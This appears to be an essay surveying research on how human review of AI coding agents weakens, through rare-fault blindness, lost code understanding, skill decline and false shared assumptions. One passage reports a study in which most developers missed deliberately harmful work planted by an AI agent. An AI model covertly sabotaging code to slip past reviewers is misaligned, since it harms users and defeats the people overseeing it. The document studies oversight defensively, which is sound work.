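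Signal detection theory helps to explain what changes. It separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. H is the share of targets that a person reports, F is the share of harmless cases that the person reports by mistake, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve:

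sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher c means that the person is more reluctant to report anything. The radiologists raised false alarms on 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, which gives a c of −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in the clinic. They therefore wanted more evidence in the clinic, where cancer was rare. Sensitivity fell from 1.79 to 1.37, but this result is uncertain because the difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

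*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found a large shift in the criterion, averaging 1.8 standard deviations, and no reliable change in sensitivity. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be too high.

Wanting more evidence is often reasonable when faults are rare. Suppose that 70% of faulty changes contain an odd-looking line, and so do 10% of sound ones. If 20% of all changes are faulty, 64% of the changes with an odd line are faulty. If only 2% of all changes are faulty, that share falls to 12.5%, so seven out of eight questions about odd lines waste a colleague's time. A reviewer who learns this from experience may stop asking, and will then let through the one in eight of these changes that is faulty.

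Lapses of attention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering.

The rarity of each kind of target also matters. Players searching for illegal items in a game found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Faulty changes might be fairly common at the shop while one kind, such as a missing reference number, comes up once in two years.

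Applying these findings to code review is an extrapolation. Participants in the experiments searched for something they could see, whereas a reviewer has to work out what the code does. Reviewers also get much less feedback, and may learn about a missed fault months later or never. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and warn that laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate the effect.

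In some classification tasks without feedback, people shifted the other way, counting more things as targets as the real ones became rare. A reviewer who seldom sees a serious fault might similarly begin to treat matters of style as serious. If the prevalence effect does apply to reviewers, experience probably offers them little protection. The pooled studies showed no reliable difference between professionals and novices, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists airport screeners and drivers among the people prone to it.

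### Fewer escaped errors despite weaker oversight

Some invented numbers show why a prevalence effect in code review would be easy to overlook. Suppose that a team's reviewers examine 100 changes, each with one error at most, and that the agent improves a great deal between one year and the next:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes per 100 | 20 | 2 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 70% | 40% |
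| Errors that escape per 100 changes | 6 | 1.2 |

The reviewers have become much worse at catching errors, yet only a fifth as many get past them. A manager who counts escaped errors would see an improvement, and customers might well be better off. Weaker oversight does not always mean more harm. The total harm from escaped errors is

changes × share faulty × share missed × average harm per escaped error

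In the second year, a fifth as many errors escape per change, so the total harm stays lower unless the number of changes multiplied by the damage per escaped error grows more than fivefold. The company that He and colleagues studied grew to handle 3.1 times as many changes. If the workload here grew as much, about 3.7 errors would escape in the second year for every 100 changes made in the first. The total harm would then match the first year's if each escaped error did about 1.6 times as much damage as before.

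As an agent improves, the average damage per error could well rise. The agent may first stop making slips that are easy to spot, such as a misspelt variable, while still making mistakes that come from facts nobody wrote down. More of the remaining errors would then be like the shop's double charge.

A low catch rate also leaves the team exposed if the agent gets worse. If the team moves the agent to an unfamiliar part of the codebase and 20 changes in 100 are faulty again, reviewers who still catch 40% of errors will miss 12, twice as many as in the first year. The reviewers might become more alert once they notice the change, but to notice it they first have to catch some of the new errors or hear about them from customers.

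### How reviewers treat code they believe AI wrote

Reviewers might read code less carefully when they know an agent wrote it, or they might read it with more suspicion. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as each reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code before ChatGPT existed. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and showed the same passages unlabelled to other participants. This separates the effect of the label from any real difference between human and AI code.

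The participants looked longer at a passage when it had the label, though the label made almost no difference for very short passages. They spent about 5 seconds (a third) longer on a fairly complex six-line passage and about 15 seconds (60%) longer on a 25-line one. These times count only fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one point for more than a fifth of a second.

Many participants said they had also read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements did not support this. Khojah and colleagues measured how far the eye jumped between fixations, taking short jumps as a sign of line-by-line reading and long ones as a sign of skipping. The jumps were about the same length with and without the label.

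The study doesn't show whether the extra seconds help people find faults. The researchers planted faults in the files to make the task realistic, but did not measure how many the participants found. In an earlier eye-tracking study that they cite, people who looked longer at faulty code found more of the faults. Looking longer may have helped, or people may have kept looking at faults because they had already spotted them.

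The label had the opposite effect from what complacency would produce. This is consistent with the company records, in which AI-written changes drew slightly more comments than other changes. But the session lasted only an hour, and participants had no chance to learn whether the fictional tool was usually right, so the experiment is weak evidence about reviewers who have watched the same agent do well for months. And when a team's agents write nearly everything, the label appears on nearly every change, so reviewers can't use it to decide where to look.

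Beliefs about AI also affected what people looked for. Twenty participants said they judged all the code the same way, and 12 said they applied different standards to the labelled passages. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for poor style and inconsistency because they expected the logic to be sound, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. One test manager who trusted AI more reported paying little attention to labelled code when short of time, yet spent longer on it than on the rest. One game developer said that strange code from a person probably has a reason behind it, whereas strange code from an AI immediately looks suspect. That suspicion would help a reviewer catch needless complexity, but it would help less with the shop's retry, which looks ordinary.

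*An Eye for Trust* (2026) cites other experiments, using medical imaging and eye tracking, in which reviewers behaved differently depending on who they thought had written the code. In an experiment by Bertram and colleagues, which Khojah and colleagues describe, reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had made the change. This is a reasonable way to save time if somebody else wrote the tests, but not if the agent did. *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, found that 94% of more than 100 developers did not notice deliberately harmful work by an AI agent. Ordinary mistakes may be easier to catch because nobody is trying to hide them.

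The labels in the eye-tracking experiment included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants said they used it. Seven read it as documentation to help them understand the code. Five treated it as a requirement, looking back and forth to check the code against it, and two did both. This check can show that an agent misunderstood its instructions. But the engineer who asked for the shop's retry did not mention the reference number, so a reviewer who compared the code with the request would find that they matched.

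## How engineers lose understanding of code they did not write

Suppose the shop's reviewer is rested, has a free hour and suspects that something is wrong with the retry. The diff shows a loop that calls the shop's existing payment function up to three times. It does not show that this function accepts an optional reference number, because the agent did not change the function. To notice that the loop omits this number, the reviewer needs a mental model of the payment code, which is an understanding of how its parts work together that is good enough to predict what a change will do.

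Programmers build much of this understanding while they write code. An engineer adding the retry by hand would have had to look up the payment function to call it, and might have wondered what the optional number was for. A failed first attempt might have shown how the payment company responds to a repeated request. An engineer who gives the job to an agent can skip all of this and still receive code that passes its tests.

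Reviewers have always read code that somebody else wrote, but they could usually ask the author about it. When an agent writes the code, the engineer who requested it may know little more about it than the reviewer.

### Cognitive debt, technical debt and intent debt

Cognitive debt is the gap between what a team understands about its software and what it needs to understand to work on it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) uses a similar definition from Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher and co-author of the paper. Storey distinguishes cognitive debt from technical debt, which consists of shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder, and from intent debt, which is the lack of the written record of goals and reasons that both people and agents need.

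The shop could have any one of the three kinds of debt without the others. If an agent pastes slightly different retry loops into five files, the shop has technical debt. If the code is tidy but nobody can explain what happens when the payment server responds late, it has cognitive debt. The unwritten rule about reference numbers is intent debt, which does little harm while the people who remember the double payments still work there and review the payment code. Once they leave, it becomes cognitive debt as well, because newcomers have nowhere to read the rule. Storey proposes a model in which intent debt can lead to cognitive debt in this way, and Tavantzis and colleagues call for studies to test it.

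A team that confuses these debts may choose the wrong remedy. Tavantzis and colleagues cite a practitioner who says that engineers blame messy code and poor architecture when the real problem is that nobody understands the system. In that case, tidying the code would help only if people learned how it worked while doing so.

The size of the debt also depends on what the team needs to know. A team that will throw away a prototype next week doesn't need to understand it. Some engineers expect that teams will need to understand less of their lasting software too. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and related tools. One compared distrust of AI-written code to the early distrust of compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. Most programmers eventually stopped reading those instructions.

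The comparison to a compiler is only partly right. A compiler translates a complete program by fixed rules, but the engineer's request for a retry left open how to handle duplicate payments. As long as requests have gaps like this, someone has to understand the code well enough to see how the agent filled them.

### Finding faults in familiar and unfamiliar code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested how well people understand code they have just produced with AI. The 35 participants included students, academic staff and professional developers. Each received three small Java tasks: removing a line break from the end of a text, converting percentages to grades, and calculating an invoice. They solved one by hand and one with a chat assistant, and only read the description of the third. In this crossover design, every participant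 worked under all three conditions, so differences in ability between people matter less. The researchers varied which task went with which condition, and did not tell participants beforehand that they would test understanding.

After checking that each solution worked, the experimenter planted four faults in it, such as a plus sign changed to a minus or a number that was off by one. Participants then searched for the faults in their two programs, and for five faults in a program they had never seen.

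| | Own code | Code from the assistant | Unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average search time | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of marks that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants missed 11.5% of the faults in their own code and 20% of those in the assistant's, and they finished 20% sooner when working on their own code. After adjusting for task, order and experience, they needed 22% less time per fault in their own code than in the assistant's, a difference that was only just significant at the 5% level. The difference between the assistant's code and unfamiliar code was larger and much more certain, so people seem to learn something about code by prompting for it and judging the answer.

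A colleague reviewing a change normally starts from the third column, no matter who wrote the code. AI moves the person that colleague can ask for help from the first column to the second.

The assistant also cut the average programming time from about 25 minutes to under 15, which more than offset the extra half-minute of searching. The extra missed faults could matter more. As far as the researchers could tell from screen recordings, participants did not make up for their weaker understanding by checking the assistant's code more. Ten admitted that they had checked it only superficially, and one of them explained, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

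Understanding was weakest among people who took most of their final code from the assistant and pasted the task description into it instead of writing their own prompts. People with either habit took longer to find faults, and those with both took longer than the two separate effects would suggest. Oertel and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and people may have copied more because they were struggling with the task.

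The experiment is a limited guide to engineering teams. Each task required only a single method (one named block of code), and a real system has far more to misunderstand. Participants used a chat assistant running on a small model, Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode switched off. An agent that edits files directly would leave them less to do and might teach them less. But a stronger model might write code closer to what they expected, which could make it easier to understand.

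The test also favoured people who remembered the code. Participants said they recognised 59% of the faults they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% of those they found in the assistant's code. Someone who remembers typing a plus sign can notice that it has become a minus, but memory would not help them find the fault in the shop's retry, which lacked the reference number from the start.

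### Results with coding agents

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Half worked with an agent that edited their files. The other half used a chatbot that was limited to explaining syntax and offering generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

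The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. But they scored much lower on 12 questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, even though the agent had shown them its edits and summarised its work. They were worse at recognising what was in their code and at saying what its parts were for. They did about as well as the other students at predicting what would happen if a part changed, which is closest to what a reviewer has to work out. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy.

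All the students then had 20 minutes to add three features with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well. The students who had used the agent began with better code but understood it less, and these effects seem to have cancelled out. So understanding code less doesn't necessarily make the next change harder, at least in a small program where the agent wrote good code.

Students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, while those who let edits through by typing the next prompt averaged 62%. The first group also knew more about web programming to begin with. Even so, they scored lower on average than the chatbot group, which suggests that reviewing the agent's code taught them less than writing it would have.

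Experienced developers can finish with working code they cannot explain. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed ten experienced developers using GitHub Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines. One passed 112 of the 136 tests but scored 0 out of 14 for explaining the work. This developer often asked the agent to check its own work and said, "I didn't really look at any files." Another passed only 31 tests but scored 10 for explaining the work.

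Test results matched understanding for the other eight people. Four of them did well on both while spending only 1.5% of their time browsing the code and about a quarter watching the agent work. Ten people are too few to show that watching helped, but it remains possible that engineers can follow an agent's work without writing much code.

As Oertel and colleagues summarise them, two other small studies found no clear loss of understanding. In one, 15 people using Copilot on an existing codebase performed better but didn't understand the code any better. In the other, Alakmeh and colleagues studied 21 participants and found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. Tavantzis and colleagues cite the second study as evidence of harm, because participants who let AI steer their work could complete tasks but were much less able to explain them. Both accounts can be accurate if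 people who used AI in other ways understood their work well enough to keep the average up. A study of 21 people could also easily miss a moderate difference.

### From one engineer to the team

A team can manage without anyone who understands the whole system, as long as someone understands each part and the others know whom to ask. To learn how AI affects this arrangement, Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources published between February 2025 and September 2026. Most were articles by practitioners, and the rest were mainly company articles and preprints. The review describes the problems these writers report but doesn't count how often each one came up, because people who write about AI may be unusually keen on it or worried about it. It is therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how common the problems are.

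The writers blame both the speed of the tools and the way people and companies respond. Polished code looks as if somebody has thought it through, so reviewers question it less. Managers reward fast delivery, and accepting code takes much less time than understanding it. When a senior engineer leaves, some of what they knew survives in notes and colleagues' memories, but the knowledge an agent gathered during a session can vanish when the session ends.

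Technical debt makes the problem worse. One interviewee in the study by Lyu and colleagues found the same thousand lines in two places because an agent had not removed the old version, so readers had to understand both. Teams sometimes knowingly put off understanding the code. Another interviewee, under pressure to keep moving, said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code."

Code review used to spread knowledge as well as catch errors. After an engineer wrote a change and a colleague reviewed it properly, at least two people understood it. If an agent writes the change and the colleague only skims it, the team may have no one who understands it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about a third of changes eventually had no human reviewer, so no colleague learned about them through review. One practitioner cited by Tavantzis and colleagues says review has changed from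 a conversation between developers into the validation of generated code.

Newer engineers may miss other conversations too. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports on interviews about junior developers. In 12 of 13 accounts, they had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something, because AI answers those questions. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and architecture. This spares senior engineers some interruptions and leaves them the questions only they can answer. But a junior engineer at the shop who asked how to write a retry might once have heard about the week of double payments. One who gets the code from an AI would have to suspect that there is a rule about retries before asking about it.

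As fewer people understand the system, those who still do take on more of the work. Tavantzis and colleagues cite a practitioner who says that a small group ends up handling the parts that need deep knowledge or affect security. Suppose four engineers know the payment code well enough to review it, and they share 40 changes a month, or ten each. If agents double the number of changes and only two of the four keep their knowledge up to date, those two must review 40 each. They may then start to skim and lose track of the code themselves. Nobody has measured how far reviews concentrate on senior engineers in this way, although one of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees complained that code authors now leave the reviewing to the people downstream.

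Engineers have also kept their knowledge fresh by handling incidents, when live software fails and needs quick repair. The shop's on-call engineer might deal with a slow payment server every few weeks and so remember how the checkout works. If an AI system takes over these routine cases, the engineer may not look at the code again until a serious failure, such as one that charges customers twice. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues says that a ten-minute fix can become a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system.

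Great Circle (2026), in an article on AI tools for operations teams, argues that engineers who stop troubleshooting lose their knowledge of the system first and their debugging skill later. They miss odd readings that they would have recognised if they had worked on the same service the week before. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, describes a similar worry that engineers get less practice when AI handles the easy incidents, and so face the hard ones knowing less about what has been happening. Both are practitioners' arguments and carry less weight than an experiment would.

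Some teams also leave the repair to AI. An interviewee told Lyu and colleagues that when people cannot understand the code behind a bug, they ask an AI to analyse and fix it, then rerun the tests. This gets the software working again, but the team still does not understand the code. In a follow-up survey of 80 people who build AI agents, 54% rated this approach effective, the lowest figure of the 12 practices surveyed.

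Weaker understanding may then let more errors through. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) gives the example of an agent that speeds up a product catalogue by querying the database directly, although the project requires all queries to go through one module. The code works and the tests pass, so a reviewer who has forgotten the rule, or never knew it, sees nothing wrong. The paper argues that such departures from the design make the system harder to understand, which makes the next departure harder to notice. It does not measure this loop, but Oertel and colleagues found that people missed the most faults in the code they knew least, which fits the idea that weaker understanding makes problems harder to notice.

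### Losing the skill itself

An engineer who does not understand the shop's retry may still be able to work it out in an afternoon. An engineer who can no longer trace a fault through unfamiliar code will have trouble with every system and will need much longer to recover that skill. Discussions often treat these two problems as one, partly because some researchers also use "cognitive debt" for a decline in a person's thinking.

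There is better evidence that using AI weakens engineers' understanding of their code than that it weakens their skills. Oertel et al. and Balepur et al. each tested people on code they had just produced and found weaker understanding when AI had written much of it. Research on skill covers more people, but its results conflict, much of it is about other kinds of work, and it deals mainly with whether people acquire a skill rather than whether they lose one they already have.

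*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to engineering work. It gave 52 developers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on the library without AI. The developers who had used the assistant scored about four points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% gap, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

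The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill people most need for finding an agent's mistakes. Developers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them how the library fails. Four people who had the assistant write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the contrast is only weak evidence that questioning the assistant helped.

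Larger studies outside programming give mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 people in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without AI by about 0.4 of a standard deviation. Most of the harm was among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. The paper also describes a supervised experiment with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 of a standard deviation, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mostly asked for explanations.

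*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a study of logic puzzles in which people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, while those who had not asked solved 3.86. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, which would explain part of the difference.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those connected with two elite international competitions. The paper's explanation is that the elite programmers used AI alongside practice, while others used it in place of practice. The researchers only observed users' records, so other differences between the groups could also be responsible.

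Experienced engineers may lose skills they already have, but this is much less certain. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected to have. A speaker featured by InfoQ applies the warning to software, where today's senior engineers learned by writing and debugging code themselves. Practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues also worry about losing their skills, but a worried engineer may only be out of practice for a few days.

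None of these experiments tracked experienced engineers through months of delegation. Lyu and colleagues interviewed someone with more than 16 years in the industry who had not written a line of code in six months but had probably submitted over 100,000 lines. To learn how such a period affects skill, researchers would have to test the same engineers' debugging before and after it, on unfamiliar code each time.

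## What the team and the agent wrongly assume they share

An engineer who understands the payment code and debugs well can still let the double charge through by assuming that the agent also knew about the reference number. People often make this mistake with one another, but ordinary conversation gives them many chances to catch it.

### How people check that they understand each other

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, define grounding as the process by which people establish that they have understood one another well enough for their current purposes. One person presents something, and the other accepts it by giving evidence that they understood. In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. The exchange in the middle is a repair, and without it he would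 not have managed to ask his question.

Clark and Brennan argue that speakers usually want more than a lack of objections before they assume they have been understood. They look for an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", a reply that fits, or signs that the listener is still paying attention. They want stronger evidence when details matter. For example, callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time.

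Working with a coding agent changes each of these steps. The prompt replaces the spoken request. Colleagues can keep a request short because they already share so much. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), a longer companion to the ten challenges paper, divides common ground into what the parties bring with them, what has happened since they began working together, and the current state of the work. An agent brings its training and can read the current state of the work in the repository. It can learn the history only where somebody wrote it down, and nobody at the shop wrote down the week of double payments.

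The engineer sees the agent start work instead of acknowledging the request. A response that fits the request is good evidence that a colleague understood it, but weaker evidence that an agent did, because an agent can produce a plausible retry for almost any payment system whether or not it has the facts about this one. The agent's closing summary resembles the caller's repetition of the telephone number, but even a perfect repetition of the request will lack any facts the engineer didn't include.

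Engineers tend to correct an agent's misunderstandings late. A colleague given the same request might interrupt to ask what happens if the first payment did go through. Clark and Brennan point out that people writing letters and email can reread and revise their words, but don't get this kind of immediate response. An engineer prompting an unattended agent doesn't get one either, and by the time the engineer sees a misunderstanding, the agent may have built a whole change on it.

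### When silence confirms a false assumption

Klein and colleagues describe a failure they found repeatedly in teams, which they call the fundamental common ground breakdown. In one example, a man named Gary asked his assistant to send the presentation he had given in Scotland to a colleague who was going to repeat it in Vienna. She sent the slides, but Gary had also meant the handouts for an exercise, which were in a separate file. The colleague confirmed receiving the presentation, and Gary thought everything was in order until the day before the trip, when he found the colleague hurrying to fill the gaps.

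The breakdown has four steps, and the shop's retry can go through them twice:

| Step | Engineer and agent | Reviewer and author |
|---|---|---|
| One party believes that the other knows something | The engineer assumes the agent knows that a retry must reuse the reference number | The reviewer assumes that the engineer and the agent considered duplicate payments |
| The other lacks it, and does not know that it is missing | Neither the request nor the files mention the rule | Neither of them considered duplicate payments |
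| The other therefore does not ask | The agent writes the retry without a question | The pull request raises no question about duplicates |
| The silence confirms the belief | The engineer concludes that the request was clear | The reviewer concludes that somebody has dealt with the matter |

The reviewer's approval then reassures the engineer, who takes it as a sign that a second person has checked the payment logic.

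According to Klein and colleagues, this is worse than a lack of shared understanding, because people interpret later events in light of the false belief. Even a reviewer who notices that the loop passes no reference number may assume that the payment function adds one automatically. The misunderstanding grows until something happens that makes no sense, such as customers complaining that they have paid twice.

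The person who could have prevented a breakdown is often not involved when it happens. On a flight from Dallas to Miami, a dispatcher rerouted the plane around a line of thunderstorms and explained the reason to the captain. The next air traffic control centre put the plane back on its original route. The captain agreed, assuming that the controllers knew about the storms. The dispatcher, who was handling about 30 other planes, did not know about the change. The plane circled on the wrong side of the storms, and as fuel ran low the crew decided to fly through them.

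Bayes' rule shows how much reassurance silence should give. Let p be the engineer's initial confidence that the agent knows the rule, and q the probability that an agent without the rule would ask about it. If an agent that knows the rule never asks, then

P(knows, given silence) = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

Suppose the engineer's initial confidence, p, is 0.6. If a colleague would ask half the time when unsure (q = 0.5), their silence should raise that confidence to 0.75. If q is only 0.05, silence should raise it to just 0.61. In the fundamental breakdown, q is zero because nobody asks about something they don't know is missing, so the engineer's confidence should stay at 0.6. An engineer who treats the agent's silence like a thoughtful colleague's becomes more confident without having learned anything.

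Machines can also drop a constraint that someone gave them. Klein and colleagues recount a simulator study in which pilots programmed altitude limits for a landing and then had to switch to a parallel runway. The limits still applied, but the cockpit software deleted them when it accepted the new runway, and the only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. Four of the 18 experienced pilots never noticed or understood what had happened, and 12 of the other 14 did so too late to keep the plane within the limits. An engineer who tells an agent to leave the refund code alone and then changes the task faces a similar question about whether the earlier instruction still holds.

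### How an older model handled misunderstandings

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) turns a puzzle that psychologists had used with pairs of people into a test for people working with AI. A Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces and explains by text chat how to build it. A Worker, who cannot see the target, chooses from 24 pieces, many of which look alike. Each of 40 people played one role, with an AI model in the other. In half of the pairs, the Helper also received snapshots of the Worker's progress. After a practice round, each pair solved four puzzles that reused the same pieces, which gave them a chance to develop names for the pieces and get faster.

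Pairs completed significantly more puzzles correctly when the Helper could see the Worker's progress. In earlier studies, pairs of people who lost this shared view compensated by describing things in more detail and asking more questions. The human-AI pairs used about as many words with or without it. When a person was guiding the AI, both sides made fewer clarifications and repairs without the shared view, even though they had more errors to correct. Accuracy did not improve over the four puzzles in either condition.

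The chat logs suggest part of the reason. When one participant asked "is that right?", the AI replied that it could not see the participant's progress and went on to the next piece. Another participant told the AI to rotate a piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle. People may also contribute to the problem. Poelitz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI.

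The only model tested was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Much stronger models have since replaced it, and they may ask more questions and forget less. The value of a shared view probably depends less on the model. But the Helper could spot a misplaced piece only by comparing it with the target pattern. A diff shows a reviewer the agent's work but not the correct result, so a reviewer who doesn't have the rule about reference numbers in mind has nothing to compare the retry with.

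### What teams write down for their agents

Many teams try to supply the missing knowledge in context files, text files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that an agent loads at the start of every session. A wrong statement in one of these files can mislead the agent repeatedly. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) compares 3,602 context files from 3,346 open-source projects, as they stood in early 2026, with the code they describe. It examines 41,090 path claims, which name files and folders in a project, and 184 dependency rules, which restrict what each part of the code may import from other parts or from outside libraries.

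The path claims were mostly right. A program could not find 5.3% of the paths, but when the researchers examined a sample of these by hand, only 42% were real errors. The others included placeholders and examples. Multiplying the two gives the estimated error rate:

0.053 × 0.42 = 0.022

About 2.2% of claims about file paths were wrong, compared with an estimated 3.5% in the same projects' READMEs, which are introductions written mainly for human readers. Teams also maintained the files better than common complaints about documentation suggest. By the end of the study, they had fixed 61% of the correct claims that went out of date because someone moved or deleted a file, usually in the same commit (saved change) as the move. The claims that nobody fixed had been wrong for a median of 59 days.

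The dependency rules did worse. At least 33 of the 184 (18%) did not match the code when the team wrote them. In 26 of those 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first context file. One team banned a library from its business code when 107 imports there already broke the rule. Some of these rules describe a migration that the team intends to finish, but most of the files do not mention this. A new colleague who noticed the contradiction would probably ask about it. An agent would find both the rule and 107 counterexamples, and Ghimire and Damian did not test whether agents follow the rule or the existing code.

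New violations were rare. Among commits with signs of agent help, 0.29% broke a rule, compared with 0.16% of other commits, but this comparison is based on only 14 violations and the difference could easily be due to chance. The 18% is probably too low, because when the researchers checked 40 rules that the program had passed, they found that it had missed a violation in five. The figure covers only rules that a program can test by reading import statements, and about half of the sentences that stated a dependency rule were too vague for that. The shop's rule concerns how to call a function, so the study would have excluded it even if somebody had written it down.

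### The outdated wiki at Amazon

Old documentation featured in a dispute over outages at Amazon's retail website in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four severe incidents in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents its engineers reviewed involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the incident to a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too widely, and called the cause unrelated to AI. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

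The Financial Times had reported a broader problem, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). An Amazon briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Roytburg adds that, according to the Financial Times, someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

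The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. The note covered incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's statement is about a few recent ones. A change can also be AI-assisted without containing AI-written code, as when an engineer acts on an AI tool's advice. The accounts do contradict each other on what followed. According to the newspaper's article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* (2026), the note requires junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026). Amazon also says that the Financial Times corrected some of its original claims, and that its cloud division AWS, which had a separate incident in December 2025, was not involved.

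NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that an Amazon AI tool called Q helped trigger an incident on 2 March in which customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Amazon's statement gives no date for the wiki incident, so the two may or may not be the same. NDTV also reports that Amazon now wants two people to review each change to critical systems. That is compatible with Amazon's denial if the rule applies whether or not an engineer used AI.

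Amazon's short description fits the fundamental common ground breakdown, although the details are not public. The engineer presumably believed that the advice described the system as it was. If nothing on the page marked it as out of date, the tool had no basis for adding a warning, and an answer without a warning looks as if somebody has checked it. A person could have read the same page and made the same mistake, as Amazon argues, but someone who opens an old wiki page may see that nobody has edited it for three years, or recognise the name of a server that no longer exists. A newly written answer can remove those clues. A rule requiring extra review of AI-written code would also have missed this change because, by Amazon's account, a person made it.

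### Whether more context would close the gap

Models can now take in more text at once, some agents keep notes between sessions, and teams can write better documentation. All of this should help if the problem is missing knowledge, and to some extent it does. A capable agent at the shop might notice that the payment function accepts an optional reference number, look up its purpose in the payment company's public documentation, and write a correct retry even though nobody mentioned the rule.

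Writing the rule down would probably help too. Ghimire and Damian's review describes a study in which the most useful instructions were prohibitions, such as telling the agent not to rewrite unrelated code. Another study examined 160 updates to teams' rule files and found that the code followed the rules more often afterwards. But developers in that study said they changed their rules mainly to correct errors the AI had already made. If the shop did the same, it would add its rule after the second week of double payments.

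Evidence that more text helps in general is weaker. One study in the review found that context files reduced agents' running time, but other controlled studies found higher costs and little or no gain in completed tasks. General overviews of a repository did not help. Agents also followed instructions less well as a session went on, so an agent can have a rule in its context and still break it. People rarely delete old instructions, and the files keep growing. The tool at Amazon already had a document to draw on, but the document was out of date. More documentation helps such a tool only if it can identify which parts are current.

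Memory between sessions has similar limits. It can preserve a correction, but someone must first notice the error and correct it. A remembered fact can also go out of date, just as a wiki page can. The studies in the review concern written files, so they provide little evidence of how well memory works in practice.

Klein and colleagues went further in 2004, arguing that no amount of procedure or documentation can completely prevent these breakdowns. While people build common ground in one respect, they lose it in another, because each of them sees different information and interprets it differently. Their argument rests on case studies of human teams, and it doesn't rule out documentation preventing most breakdowns. But if agents knew the relevant rule 95 times out of 100, engineers would have less reason to check, and they still couldn't tell from an agent's silence whether they were facing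 one of the other five cases.

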